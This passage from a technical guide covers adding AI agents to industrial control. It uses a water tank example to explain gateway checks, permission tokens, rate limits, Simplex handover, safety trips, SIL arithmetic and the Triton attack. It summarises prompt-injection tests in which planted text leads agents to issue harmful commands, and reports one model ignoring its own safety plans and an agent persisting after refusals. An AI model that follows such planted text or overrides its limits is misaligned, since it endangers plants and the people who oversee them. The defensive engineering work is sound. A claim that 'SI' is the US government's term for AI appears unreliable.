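Owners can also open the connection only for planned work. If engineers need it for two hours a week, it is closed 98.8% of the time. This protects well against an intruder who arrives at a random moment, but less well against an assistant, because engineers are most likely to ask for help while they are working on the machine, when the connection is open. An approved assistant with access to the exported readings would give them less reason to install their own.

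### Three places for an agent

An agent can sit outside the plant with read-only access to data, outside the plant with write access through a broker, or inside the plant on an edge computer next to the machines.

| Placement | Benefit | Delay before a change | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside, read-only | Forecasts, diagnosis and advice | Minutes to hours, because a person makes the change | Leaked data, and bad advice that someone follows |
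| Outside, brokered writes | Can adjust a few chosen settings | Seconds to minutes, or longer if a person must approve | Harmful values within the permitted range, and flaws in the software on the return path |
| Inside, at the edge | Direct access to local data; can work without the internet if the model runs on site | Mainly the time the model takes | Every machine the agent's computer can reach |

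Moving an agent inside the plant network may save only a few seconds. Suppose the model takes ten seconds to decide. In the tank's design, a reading is on average 2.5 seconds old when the outside agent uses it, and a proposal waits an average of one second for collection. Ignoring the time for checks, the outside agent takes about 13.5 seconds and an edge agent about ten. With 100 litres a minute flowing in, the level rises by 1.1 cm with the outside agent and 0.8 cm with the edge agent.

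If the archive exported readings only once a minute, the average total would rise to 41 seconds and the difference in level to 2.6 cm. An owner who wants a faster agent should therefore first export the readings more often.

The difference in exposure is much larger. Unless its computer has its own network zone, a misled edge agent starts on the controller's network, as PLCBench's agents did. An edge agent that uses a cloud model also needs a connection from the plant to the outside, which removes one of the reasons for putting the agent at the edge.

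Some tasks still justify an edge agent. A robot cell may have to keep working when the internet fails, and several cameras can produce more video than the plant's operators want to send off-site. Even then, the agent's computer should be able to reach only the machines its task requires. For the tank, a read-only agent is enough if the target level changes once a week. Brokered writes make sense if the agent adjusts the target level several times a day.

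### What a narrow return path gives up

People who plan smart factories object that a one-way flow of data wastes much of the benefit of AI. An optimiser that finds a better setting but can't apply it leaves the work to an operator, who may be busy. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industry, has tried to solve this problem with two recommendations. NE 175 gives outside programs read-only access to plant data, and NE 178 adds a controlled way for them to request changes. Both leave the plant's existing control structure in place.

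*Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024) describes a prototype built for a single water tank with an inlet valve and an outlet valve. An outside program can only request that the inlet be opened or closed, and it doesn't need to know the valve's number or address. A first server verifies who is asking and translates the request into a change to a particular valve. A second server, which has no direct contact with the outside program, finds the corresponding variable in the control system and decides whether the plant's current state allows the change. For example, it refuses to close the inlet if the water level is less than halfway between the tank's minimum and maximum, because the water might not come back on. Each server logs the request and sends a reply.

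The plant owner can add or remove types of request and decide who may make each one. But the prototype treats a valve as moved once its variable changes, so a reply of "implemented" doesn't prove that the water has stopped. Pakala and Diedrich don't report how long a request takes or test the system against attacks. NE 178 was a draft when they wrote the paper, but NAMUR has since published it, according to Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*.

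A path like this still gives an agent most of what it needs to make slow adjustments. Joo and Kim's agent could change one setting per run and received a prompt every ten minutes, so it would easily be able to work this way. The plant also keeps running if the agent or the connection fails.

The agent can no longer do anything that nobody has listed. If the tank's inlet sticks and the remedy is to close and reopen it twice, an agent that can only propose levels has to ask a person. Engineers must also define every type of request and do more work to maintain them each time the plant changes. Under time pressure they may add a general request that can write any value, and the path then protects little more than a direct connection would.

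Rapid experiments don't fit either. The agent that tuned QuEra's laser ran about 12,500 trials, which would take almost nine days at one request a minute. An agent that has to learn this way needs a test rig on a separate network, where it can make mistakes without affecting the plant.

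## Checking each command before it reaches the device

In the network design for the tank, a program on the plant side acts as a gateway between the agent and the controller. For each command, it has to check in turn

- which agent sent the command, and for whom that agent works;
- whether the agent has permission for this action on this device;
- whether the value is reasonable and in the right unit;
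- whether the command is safe in the current state of the process; and
- how many such commands the device has received recently.

These checks have to run in ordinary software outside the model, because a fixed program applies the same rule every time, whatever text comes with the command. A model can ignore a rule in its prompt, as Claude ignored its own safety plans in the laser experiment, and planted text can override the rule.

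*Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for networks of small devices in which language models propose security measures, but a fixed program makes the final selection from a list of ten. The program rejects combinations that conflict or need too much computing power. An attacker who distorts the models' input may still cause a poor choice among the ten measures, but can't add a new one to the list.

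### Permission tokens

A signature on a message shows who sent it, but not what the sender may do. To show what it may do, the agent can use a permission token, a small piece of data that an authorisation server issues and the agent's software sends with every request. The tank agent's token could name the agent and the shift supervisor it works for, permit only setpoint proposals for tank 1, and expire after 15 minutes. The model never needs to see the token, so planted text can't make the model reveal it.

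Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how tool servers on a network should use such tokens. If a token lacks the necessary permission, the server refuses the request and names the missing permission. The protocol recommends that software acting for a user then request a token that includes it. A user who approves these requests out of habit lets a misled agent widen its own permissions. Authorisation is also optional in the protocol, and tool servers that run as local programs on the agent's computer take their credentials from that computer's settings instead.

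A server must accept only tokens issued for that server, so a thief can't use a tank-control agent's token to open a door. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a server from passing an agent's token on to another service. Without that token, the next machine's log doesn't name the agent or person behind a command. IETF's draft *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026) proposes tokens that keep both names through a chain of services.

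Most tokens specify which actions an agent may take but not which values it may set. In the Device Context Protocol, for example, a token can permit an agent to change a lamp's brightness, but it can't cap the brightness or limit how often the agent changes it. *RFC 9396* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) adds a field for finer permissions to OAuth, the authorisation standard that MCP uses. This field could limit the tank agent to certain levels.

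Official guidance on all this is still at an early stage. The US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of NIST, is collecting comments on a possible project, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

### The tank's rules

A token can show that the agent may propose a setpoint, but the gateway still has to judge the proposal. Suppose a pump feeds the tank, and the controller starts it whenever the water is below the setpoint. Frequent starts overheat the motor and wear it out. The gateway could have these rules:

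1. The setpoint must be between 1.0 and 2.0 m.
2. The setpoint may change by at most 0.1 m in any ten minutes.
3. The agent may not raise the setpoint if the pump has already started six times in the past hour.
4. The agent may not raise the setpoint unless the tank's hatch is closed and the latest level reading is less than ten seconds old.

The range is narrower than the 0.5 to 2.5 m in the tank's Thing Description because the agent doesn't need the extremes. For the second rule, the gateway adds the size of the new change to those it has accepted in the past ten minutes:

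*d* + |*s*_new − *s*_old| ≤ 0.1 m,

where *d* is the total of the earlier changes, whether up or down. The ten minutes have to run back from the current request. With fixed blocks of ten minutes, the agent could change the setpoint by 0.1 m at 10:09 and again at 10:10.

This limit also makes a stolen token less useful. If the token expires after 15 minutes, a thief has time to raise the setpoint by 0.1 m twice, ten minutes apart, which adds 400 litres in total. An intruder who controls the agent's computer can keep requesting new tokens, but would still need at least 40 minutes to raise the setpoint from 1.5 m to the maximum of 2.0 m.

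### Three requests

In the first request in the table, the agent asks for 10 cm more water because an operator told it to. In the second, it proposes 2.5 m because of planted text. The third is the last of seven requests, made one minute apart, that each raise the setpoint by 1 cm. The pump had started twice in the hour before each of the first two requests. In the third case, it had started only in response to the agent's own changes.

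| Check | 1.50 to 1.60 m | 1.50 to 2.50 m | 1.56 to 1.57 m, after six similar rises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid token for setpoint proposals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Between 1.0 and 2.0 m | Yes | No | Yes |
| Change in ten minutes | 0.10 m | 1.00 m (too much) | 0.07 m |
| Hatch closed, fresh reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pump starts in the past hour | 2 | 2 | 6 (no more allowed) |
| Decision | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |

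Raising the water level by 1 cm takes 20 litres, so a pump that delivers 100 litres a minute runs for only 12 seconds. A gateway that checked each command separately would accept ten such commands in ten minutes, and the pump would start ten times. A single command to raise the level by 10 cm would add the same amount of water with one start. The repeated starts would wear out the pump, and an agent could cause them without any attacker by making a small correction after every reading.

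The change limit would also catch an agent that confuses 2 feet with 2 m, which the range check misses.

A device such as a pump needs a single count of the commands it receives from all agents. *HACP* (Sun, 2026), a draft protocol for agents and small computers, recommends rate limits for each session and tool, though the draft expired in November. Under those limits, two agents with separate sessions could each use up the full allowance on the same pump. A prototype from the network company Fastly, built for Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, sets quotas for each device instead. *Building for the Model Hardware Standard* (Spires) says this is because repeated commands cause wear even when they are legitimate.

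For tasks with several steps, the HACP server checks the tool and parameters of every step before it runs any, so a mistake in step three can't leave a task half finished. But this early check can't predict what state the first step will leave the machine in, so the gateway has to check the process state again before each step. The server also gives each tool a risk level from 0 to 3 and by default refuses level 3, which covers irreversible and safety-critical actions.

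### Refusals in a real plant

Joo and Kim's air-handling plant uses a similar sequence of checks. Its software first compares the agent's chosen setpoint with a list for that run, then checks that the value is within the permitted range. It refuses the command if a person has recently changed something in the plant. Finally, it limits the size of each step, the total change and the time between changes.

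In 14 live runs, this software refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen named a setpoint that the agent wasn't allowed to change, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one made too large a change in a single step. The researchers hadn't told the agents which setpoint they could change or within what limits, so the agents had to learn this from the refusals, and the 41% refusal rate shouldn't be read as an error rate. Eleven of the refused commands were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's documentation advises adjusting together with the supply-air temperature.

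In one run, an agent switched to the permitted setpoint ten seconds after a refusal. In another, an agent reached the limit on total change and kept requesting further changes until five refusals in a row ended the run. A gateway should therefore give the reason for a refusal, but also stop an agent that keeps making refused requests.

### The smart-lamp test

*Device Context Protocol*, a May 2026 study by Dongxu Yang, tested such checks against deliberately misleading prompts. Yang gave five language models from four vendors three tools to set a smart lamp's brightness, change its label and reboot it. The prompts led the models to make 675 tool calls. Yang ran each call through the checks of the Device Context Protocol (DCP) and other protocols to see which would refuse it before it reached the lamp.

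In one group of prompts, the models called the reboot tool 138 times without permission. DCP refused all 138 calls, while plain MCP refused none. This shows that DCP's permission check worked, but it wasn't a hard test because the token didn't grant permission to reboot. Plain MCP was also at a disadvantage because the comparison left out its optional authorisation, which would let a server refuse such calls.

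The prompt-injection attacks led to 160 calls. In seven, the model tried to reboot the lamp, and the permission check refused all seven. In the other 153, the model copied the attacker's text into the lamp's label, and DCP's limits on the length and characters of a label stopped 118 of these. In total, DCP refused 125 of the 160 calls (78%), compared with two (1%) for plain MCP. The remaining 35 labels would have reached the lamp, where another agent might later read them.

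DCP refused only 11% of the calls from prompts with out-of-range values and 6% of those from prompts with confusing units, mostly because the models had already corrected the mistake. When a prompt asked for a brightness of 200, for example, they usually sent 100.

A well-written schema in OpenAPI, a common format for describing web services, did exactly as well as DCP against the reboot calls and the injections. DCP's advantage is that it is small enough to run on cheap chips that can't run a web server. Its checks added almost no time. On the same chip, a command and its reply took 15.60 milliseconds with DCP and 15.59 with a simple format that has no checks.

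DCP's rules also improved during the study. In a first run with 295 calls, DCP stopped 30% of the injections and OpenAPI stopped 50%. After Yang added the limits on label text and repeated the test with the same calls, DCP also stopped 50%. The 78% comes from a larger set of 675 calls, but that set used the same kind of attack, so new kinds might succeed more often. A lamp is also easy to protect, because any brightness from 0 to 100% is harmless at nearly any time.

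### Checking the state of the process

A gateway can judge whether a command suits a plant's current state by using more detailed rules or by simulating what the command would do. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compares both approaches on a simulated chemical plant that makes acetone. The agent can change setpoints, adjust the feed and start spare pumps. Each of the 20 scenarios includes one to three faults, such as a pump failure or a leak. Without an agent, the plant stops in 18 of them.

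One scenario shows why a range check isn't enough. A drum that collects liquid from the distillation column started to leak at minute 10. The agent lowered the drum's level setpoint to a value within the permitted range, which made the controller draw off even more liquid. The plant stopped at about minute 23, but without the agent it would have lasted until minute 46.

The simulation check could prevent this. It copies the current state of the plant and simulates the next 30 minutes twice, once with the agent's plan and once with no action. In the leak scenario, the check chose a plan that reduced the plant's feed and the demand on the drum, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

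The detailed rules follow a framework in *ADMITBench* (2026) for deciding whether an action is admissible given the evidence, the agent's authority and the state of the plant. To change a setpoint, the agent must cite readings from a trusted record and confirm that the measurement has been verified; it can't use its own diagnosis as evidence.

The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended with the plant stopped. Every version also had a basic check of command types and ranges. With "repeated decisions", the agent could act every five minutes while the fault lasted. With "event-driven decisions", it acted only when something new happened, and it also received more detailed feedback on rejected plans.

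| Additional check | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano, event-driven decisions | Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| Second call to the same model | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Detailed rules | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Detailed rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The researchers ran each scenario only once per version, so a difference of one or two stops means little. Two other models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, had seven or eight stops whichever check they used. All four are small models, and stronger ones might propose better plans. The second call to the same model is the least convincing check, probably because the model repeats its own mistakes.

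Giving Llama 3.2 3B the detailed rules produced the largest improvement. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the model did nothing without the rules, but with them it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the required record and the feedback on rejected plans guided the model towards a useful action, so refusing bad commands may not have been the main reason for the improvement.

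The simulation was an exact copy of the plant, and the researchers paused the plant's clock while the agent and the checks ran, neither of which would be possible with a real plant. With Mistral 7B and the simulation, a decision took 405 seconds (6.75 minutes) on average. The fastest fault stopped the plant 6.9 minutes after it began, so in a real plant the decision could easily have come too late. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a system that sets a time limit and, if it finds no safe plan by then, hands control to the plant's safety system.

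A dry run is a simpler kind of trial. In DCP, a device can reply to a command marked as a trial with the expected result, without carrying out the command. This works well for a lamp, but for the tank, a trial that returned only the new setpoint would give no information about the pump or the water.

### What the checks miss

Even a simulation overlooks harm that builds up slowly. Thirty simulated minutes of pumping don't show wear on a motor unless someone has included it in the model. Comparing each plan with doing nothing can also miss a gradual drift. When OperAItor combines its rules with the simulation, it measures how much of the normal safety margin remains. For the tank, with a normal level of 1.5 m and a trip level of 2.7 m, the margin at level *h* would be

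*m* = (2.7 − *h*) / (2.7 − 1.5).

The system rejects a plan if it lowers this margin by more than 0.2, or 24 cm of water, compared with no action. A 10 cm rise passes, and another 10 cm rise ten minutes later also passes because the comparison starts again from the new level. The tank therefore still needs a fixed upper limit.

A command can also do harm for reasons that the gateway has no information about. Suppose the building's fire sprinklers draw on the tank. An agent could gradually lower the setpoint to 1.0 m without breaking any rule, but once people had used the water above that level, the sprinklers would have 1,000 litres less than usual. The owner could raise the minimum, but only after recognising that the sprinklers need the water. Rules can miss hazards that their author doesn't know about. In a separate test, OperAItor's detailed rules blocked only 12 of 20 proposals that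 the researchers had designed to be inadmissible.

The checks can also fail when sensor readings are false. If the hatch switch sticks in the closed position, the gateway accepts a higher setpoint even when someone is inside the tank. A stuck level sensor can make the tank overflow without any new command for the gateway to refuse.

### Gateway, driver or device

An intruder who takes over the gateway can switch off the rules and send any command to every device behind it. Sun states that HACP doesn't protect against someone who can reconfigure the server, and Jamshidi and colleagues exclude tampering with their fixed program from their threat model. In DCP, devices rely on the gateway to approve every message and don't check permission tokens themselves. The owner can add signatures between gateway and device, but these don't help if an intruder controls the gateway.

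The owner can put some of the checks in the driver or the device instead.

| Place | Suitable checks | Ways around them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway | Identity, permission, and totals across several agents or devices | Another route to the device, or a change to the gateway's rules |
| Driver | Addresses, units and ranges for one type of device | Software that contacts the device without the driver, or a change to the driver |
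| Device or controller | Fixed limits and the state of the machine | A change to the device's own program, or a false sensor reading |

*RAG-Based Auto-Configuration for Industrial Fieldbus Devices* (2026) describes a system in which a language model configures industrial equipment. Each driver encodes the details of its protocol and checks the result before sending anything. The Modbus driver always blocks two particular register addresses, allows only certain types of command, and reads back every value it writes. These checks catch malformed commands, but a valid register address may still belong to the wrong machine.

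Checks built into the device apply to every sender, including an attacker who connects to the controller directly, as the agents in PLCBench did. But many devices are too simple to verify tokens, and a controller usually can't identify the person an agent works for.

The gateway and the controller should therefore each enforce some of the tank's rules. The gateway can verify the token and limit how fast the agent changes the setpoint. The controller should enforce the limit on pump starts, because it also starts the pump when people draw water, which the gateway can't prevent. The controller should also reject any setpoint above 2.5 m. An intruder in the gateway could then still overfill the tank to 2.5 m, but would have to change the controller's program or falsify its sensor readings to make the tank overflow.

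## Safety systems that do not depend on the agent

Plants add layers of protection that still work even if an intruder has taken over the agent, the gateway and the main controller. These layers can be simple because they only have to prevent harm, not run the process.

### Mechanical limits and interlocks

An overflow pipe just below a tank's rim carries surplus water to a drain. If it can carry as much as the inlet lets in, the water can't reach the rim, whatever the agent or the controller does. Homes have similar devices that also can't be switched off over a network. A relief valve on a water heater opens when the pressure gets too high, and a thermal cut-out disconnects an overheated heating element.

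Designers can also limit a machine's strength. Feng and colleagues point to ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people, which lists how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate. A robot with motors too weak to exceed those values is much safer if the agent controlling it is misled, although it could still injure someone if it were holding a knife.

King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* shows how much mechanical devices can reduce risk, using an example from an oil and gas plant. An electronic safety system opens a valve when the pressure in a drum gets too high. If the system fails, a bursting disc and a rupture pin valve can still relieve the pressure. King assumes that each has a 1% chance of failing, so if they fail independently, both fail in one case in 10,000. The calculation also includes a factor of 0.2, presumably the chance that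 escaping gas ignites. Even if the electronic system fails once in 20 years, the expected rate of explosions is then one in a million years.

A mechanical limit works only where one state is always safe. A front door should open in a fire and stay shut against a burglar, so no simple device can make a smart lock safe in every situation. A fixed limit also can't adjust when circumstances change, such as when someone is inside a tank.

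According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, an interlock prevents an action that might start a hazard, while a trip acts once the process has left its safe limits. At the tank, the power for the inlet valve could run through a switch on the hatch. Opening the hatch would then cut the power, and a spring would close the valve. The gateway also checks the hatch before it accepts a higher setpoint, but the wired interlock keeps the valve closed while the hatch is open, whatever the source of a command.

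An interlock resets itself, so closing the hatch restores the power. HSE advises against trips that reset themselves unless the designer can justify them. The protection in PLCBench's single tank reset itself, which let agents keep the water close to the trip level. Requiring a person to reset it would have ended the attack at the first trip.

### A separate trip for the tank

The tank's safety instrumented system could consist of a float switch at 2.7 m, a relay and a second valve in the inlet pipe. It needs its own valve because the first one may have jammed open, and its own switch because the controller's level sensor may be stuck. A spring should close the valve if the power fails. Protection that needs continuous action, such as emergency cooling, depends much more on its power supply.

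Larger plants use safety controllers instead of relays. According to CISA's *HatMan* (2019), these resemble ordinary PLCs but often have several processors, check themselves for faults and fail in a predictable way.

The need for separation became clear in December 2005, when a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed and the vapour exploded. The tank's gauge had stuck, and its independent high-level switch also failed. UKOPA (2008), an association of British pipeline operators, records the resulting recommendation that such sites install automatic overfill prevention "physically and electrically separate" from the gauge. Operators were also advised to review their maintenance, since a separate switch is useless if nobody notices it has failed.

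Two copies of the same device aren't fully independent. *GURU* (2026) notes that the main worry about digital controls in nuclear plants is a software fault that affects every identical copy at once. The usual remedy is to use different designs, such as an electronic trip backed by an overflow pipe.

### Handing over in time

A trip stops the process, but the Simplex arrangement can keep it running. In Simplex, which *GURU* traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, a simple trusted controller takes over from a complex one. At the tank, the agent could choose setpoints in normal operation, and the trusted controller could be a small program that holds the water at 1.5 m. A decision module switches control between them.

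*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The complex controller can be as capable as its designers like, but it controls the machine only while the decision module permits it. The trusted controller doesn't have to perform as well. Engineers therefore need to verify only the trusted controller and the decision module. This suits language models, which nobody can verify in advance. *ADMITBench* cites a version called Black-Box Simplex, for complex controllers whose inner workings are unavailable.

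The decision module must hand control to the trusted controller while that controller can still keep the process safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets all safety limits, and recoverable if the trusted controller can keep the process within those limits from then on. A tank filled to 2.99 m with the inlet fully open is admissible, since nothing has spilled yet, but it isn't recoverable if the valve takes five seconds to close.

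A common rule is to shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the process can move before the next check, and to switch as soon as the process leaves this smaller region. For the tank, the decision module should switch when

*h* + *r* × (*t*_check + *t*_close) ≥ 3.0 m,

where *h* is the level and *r* the fastest possible rise. With the larger inlet and no water flowing out, *r* is 1 cm a second. If the module checks once a second and the valve takes five seconds to close, the water can rise another 6 cm, so the latest safe moment to switch is at 2.94 m.

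The trip at 2.7 m is 24 cm lower, and the water would stop at 2.76 m or below. The spare height allows for factors the calculation omits, such as waves or an inaccurate float switch. It also allows for a slow valve, but only if the valve closes within 29 seconds, so the owner should time it at every test.

Finding the recoverable region takes one subtraction for the tank, but it is much harder for a machine with many moving parts. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that engineers can approximate the region with a fixed shape, which a small computer can check quickly. The shape has to be conservative, so the trusted controller takes over more often than necessary.

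*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee also depends on the decision module and the trusted controller running correctly in every cycle. If they share a computer with the complex controller, a crash of that computer's operating system removes the protection.

Many Simplex designs return control to the complex controller once the process has recovered. That makes sense after a brief malfunction, but a misled agent would probably push the process back to the limit. A person should therefore find out what happened before the agent regains control.

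### How reliable the trip is

A demand is an event that requires a safety system to act. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the system doesn't work when a demand occurs. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts these systems into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by their average PFD. The ranges below are from *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024).

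| Level | Average PFD | Reduction in risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A stuck float switch causes no trouble until the water reaches it, so the fault can stay hidden until the next test. For a simple system without spare parts, the average PFD is therefore about

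PFD = ½ × *λ* × *T*,

where *λ* is the rate of dangerous failures and *T* the time between tests. Suppose the tank's trip fails once in 100 years on average (*λ* = 0.01 a year) and someone tests it every year. Its PFD is then 0.005, which is within SIL 2.

### More demands on the same trip

The frequency of the hazard, here an overflow, is roughly the demand rate *D* multiplied by the PFD:

*H* ≈ *D* × PFD.

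With one demand in ten years, *H* is 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year, or one overflow in 2,000 years. With one demand a year, *H* is 0.005 a year, or one overflow in 200 years. These figures are illustrative, but *H* is roughly proportional to the demand rate for any trip with infrequent demands. If an agent causes demands ten times as often, an overflow becomes about ten times as likely, even if the agent has no access to the trip and the trip works as well as before.

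An agent could do this without breaking any rule. For example, it might keep the tank at 2.5 m to have more water in reserve, even though the inlet valve occasionally sticks open for a minute. With 20 litres a second flowing in and 10 flowing out, the water rises 30 cm in that time. Starting from 1.5 m, it would stop at 1.8 m, below the trip level, but starting from 2.5 m it would reach the trip level after 40 seconds. The gateway's limit of 2.0 m would prevent this, because the valve would have to stick for 140 seconds before the water reached the trip level.

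The simple formula applies only to what IEC 61508 calls low-demand mode, with no more than one demand a year. Above that, it can give absurd results. King uses a more general formula for a simple system:

*H* = *λ* × (1 − e^(−*DT*/2)).

For the tank's trip, the two compare as follows.

| Demands | Overflows by the simple formula | Overflows by King's formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One in ten years | One in 2,000 years | One in 2,050 years |
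| One a year | One in 200 years | One in 254 years |
| One a month | One in 17 years | One in 100 years |

The last figure in the middle column can't be right, because the tank overflows only if the trip has failed, and the trip fails only once in 100 years. When demands are very frequent, each failure of the trip soon leads to an overflow, so the overflow rate depends mainly on how often the trip fails.

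The owner could compensate for extra demands with a more reliable trip. With one demand a year, getting back to one overflow in 2,000 years requires a PFD of 0.0005, which is SIL 3. Alternatively, the owner could test the trip every five weeks instead of every year. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, calculate a similar case for a gas flare, where an increase from 2 to 20 demands a year raises the number of tests needed from about 4 to 36 a year. They warn that such frequent testing disrupts operations and wears out the equipment, and suggest counting successful responses to real demands as tests.

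Preventing the demands is usually cheaper. HSE advises designers to consider how failures of the ordinary control system could raise the demand rate, and not to claim that such a system fails less often than 0.00001 times an hour, or about once in 11 years. The first row of the table is already close to that limit. An agent has no comparable track record, so the owner should count how often the trip acts before and after installing the agent. The count may also fall, since agents on the simulated acetone plant often kept the process running through faults that would otherwise have stopped it.

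### When an attacker disables the trip first

Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD assumes that demands and failures of the trip are unrelated, but an attacker can cause both. If someone disables the trip and then overfills the tank, the chance that the trip fails is close to 1, whatever its SIL. The frequency of overflows then depends on how often such attacks succeed, and testing the float switch cannot measure that.

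In 2017, attackers broke into a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they moved from the office network through the operational network to the plant's safety controllers and installed malware, now known as Triton, that gave them remote control of the safety system. Several safety controllers detected an anomaly caused by bugs in the malware and shut the plant down, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion.

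The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that an employee of a Russian defence research institute and others designed Triton to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal, and that they caused two emergency shutdowns. In 2018 they allegedly tried and failed to hack a US company that ran similar refineries.

CISA thinks Triton was probably one part of a larger attack that included separate malware to disrupt the process, but investigators had not found that other part. The agency warns that people could be harmed if an attacker degraded the process and the safety system at the same time. The attackers only stopped production. An agent that repeatedly triggers a trip can also stop production, and if the trip closes the inlet to a tank that supplies fire sprinklers, that is itself a danger.

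Developing Triton took a long time and required close knowledge of one type of safety controller. AI may shorten such work, as the August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers suggests.

### Keeping the agent out

Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* identifies two conditions that helped the attackers. The plant had connected its safety system to the operational network, and the key switch on the safety controller was in program mode. This physical switch determines whether the controller accepts a new program, and someone has to turn it by hand at the controller. It only helps if it is out of program mode before an attack. According to CISA, once Triton was installed, the controller carried out its commands in any key position.

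The FBI's recommendations for safety systems can be adapted for a site with agents:

- The safety system has its own network. The tank's trip needs none, because a wire connects the float switch to the relay.
- If an agent needs data from the safety system, it gets them through a one-way gateway. It has no account or tool that can write to the system.
- The key stays in the run position, staff regularly check where the keys are, and operators get an alarm whenever the controller is in program mode.
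- The computer that programs the safety controller connects to no other network, and nobody installs an AI assistant on it.
- The safety system has its own sensors and actuators, so that a false reading in the main controller doesn't affect it.

The rule about the programming computer matters because an intruder on that computer can get past many other defences. CISA notes that Triconex controllers, the type targeted in the 2017 attack, can restrict which network addresses may contact them, but the programming computer's address is on the permitted list. Newer models check a digital signature on each program, but the same computer holds the certificates used for signing.

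These rules slow changes down, since an engineer has to walk to the cabinet with a key. The delay matters little for equipment like the tank's trip, which may need a change once in several years.

### Learned components in safety functions

CISA and its partners advise against letting language models make safety decisions, but they don't object to automatic safety decisions in general, and they count some conventional safety instrumented systems as a form of AI. They also want owners to include AI failures in their safety procedures, with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI system, and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to ordinary automation. *GURU* reports that the US nuclear regulator takes a similar position and expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety.

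Learned components could still improve protection where no simple sensor can detect the hazard. The hatch switch detects only whether the hatch is open, but a camera with a model trained to recognise people might detect someone in the tank. If the model can close the inlet valve but not open it, a person it misses is no less safe than before, as long as workers don't start to rely on the camera and skip other precautions. False alarms would interrupt the water supply, which the owner may accept if they are rare.

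ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), addresses this possibility, although it notes that some safety standards explicitly forbid AI. It sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect a safety function. The tank examples are not from the report.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the tank |
| --- | --- | --- |
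| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make decisions automatically | A model that decides when to close the safety valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, can't make decisions automatically | A model that looks for signs of a failing float switch |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A model that helps write or test the trip's program |
| C | Outside the safety system, but with an indirect effect on it | The maintenance agent, whose setpoints affect how often the trip has to act |
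| D | Outside, with no effect because of separation and limits on behaviour | An agent that only reports monthly water use |

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology using existing safety standards, while Class II needs additional methods. For Class III, no known method reduces the risk enough at any level from A to C. According to TR 5469, deep-learning models are likely to be in Class II or III, and I would put current language models in Class III. The maintenance agent would then have no recognised route to approval at level C, even though it can't interfere with the trip. Strict limits on its setpoints, such as the gateway's 2.0 m limit, would bring it closer to level D.

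TR 5469 describes arrangements much like Simplex for learned components that control equipment. These arrangements either include a conventional back-up controller or limit what the component may do. TR 5469 warns that if the limits are too tight, the component just follows them and brings no benefit.

TR 5469 describes methods but sets no requirements. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will set them, and the EU's Machinery Regulation has legal rules for safety components that learn. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 of the series covers requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system's errors, and for AI as a development tool. ISS's *Artificial intelligence* lists Part 3, which contains examples, as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. According to BSI, the series also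 considers how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. The tank's PFD of 0.005 does not account for such threats.

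## Human approval, monitoring and stopping an agent

The tank's trip acts only once the water is too high. Operators can act earlier, either by approving a command before the gateway passes it on or by stopping the agent when something looks wrong. This works only if they have enough time, information that doesn't come from the agent, and few enough requests to judge each one properly.

### Time to decide

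A smart lock opens in about half a second, so a person has to approve the command before it goes out. With the tank's larger inlet and a valve jammed open, the water takes four minutes to rise from 1.5 m to the trip level, so an operator who noticed at once could close a hand valve. But the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives ten minutes as the expected average time for an operator to assess an alarm, act and see the process recover. Four minutes is too short to rely on an operator, so the tank needs its automatic trip.

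A wrong setpoint is easier to correct afterwards. At 100 litres a minute, the water takes ten minutes to rise from 1.5 m to 2.0 m, and then the controller stops the flow.

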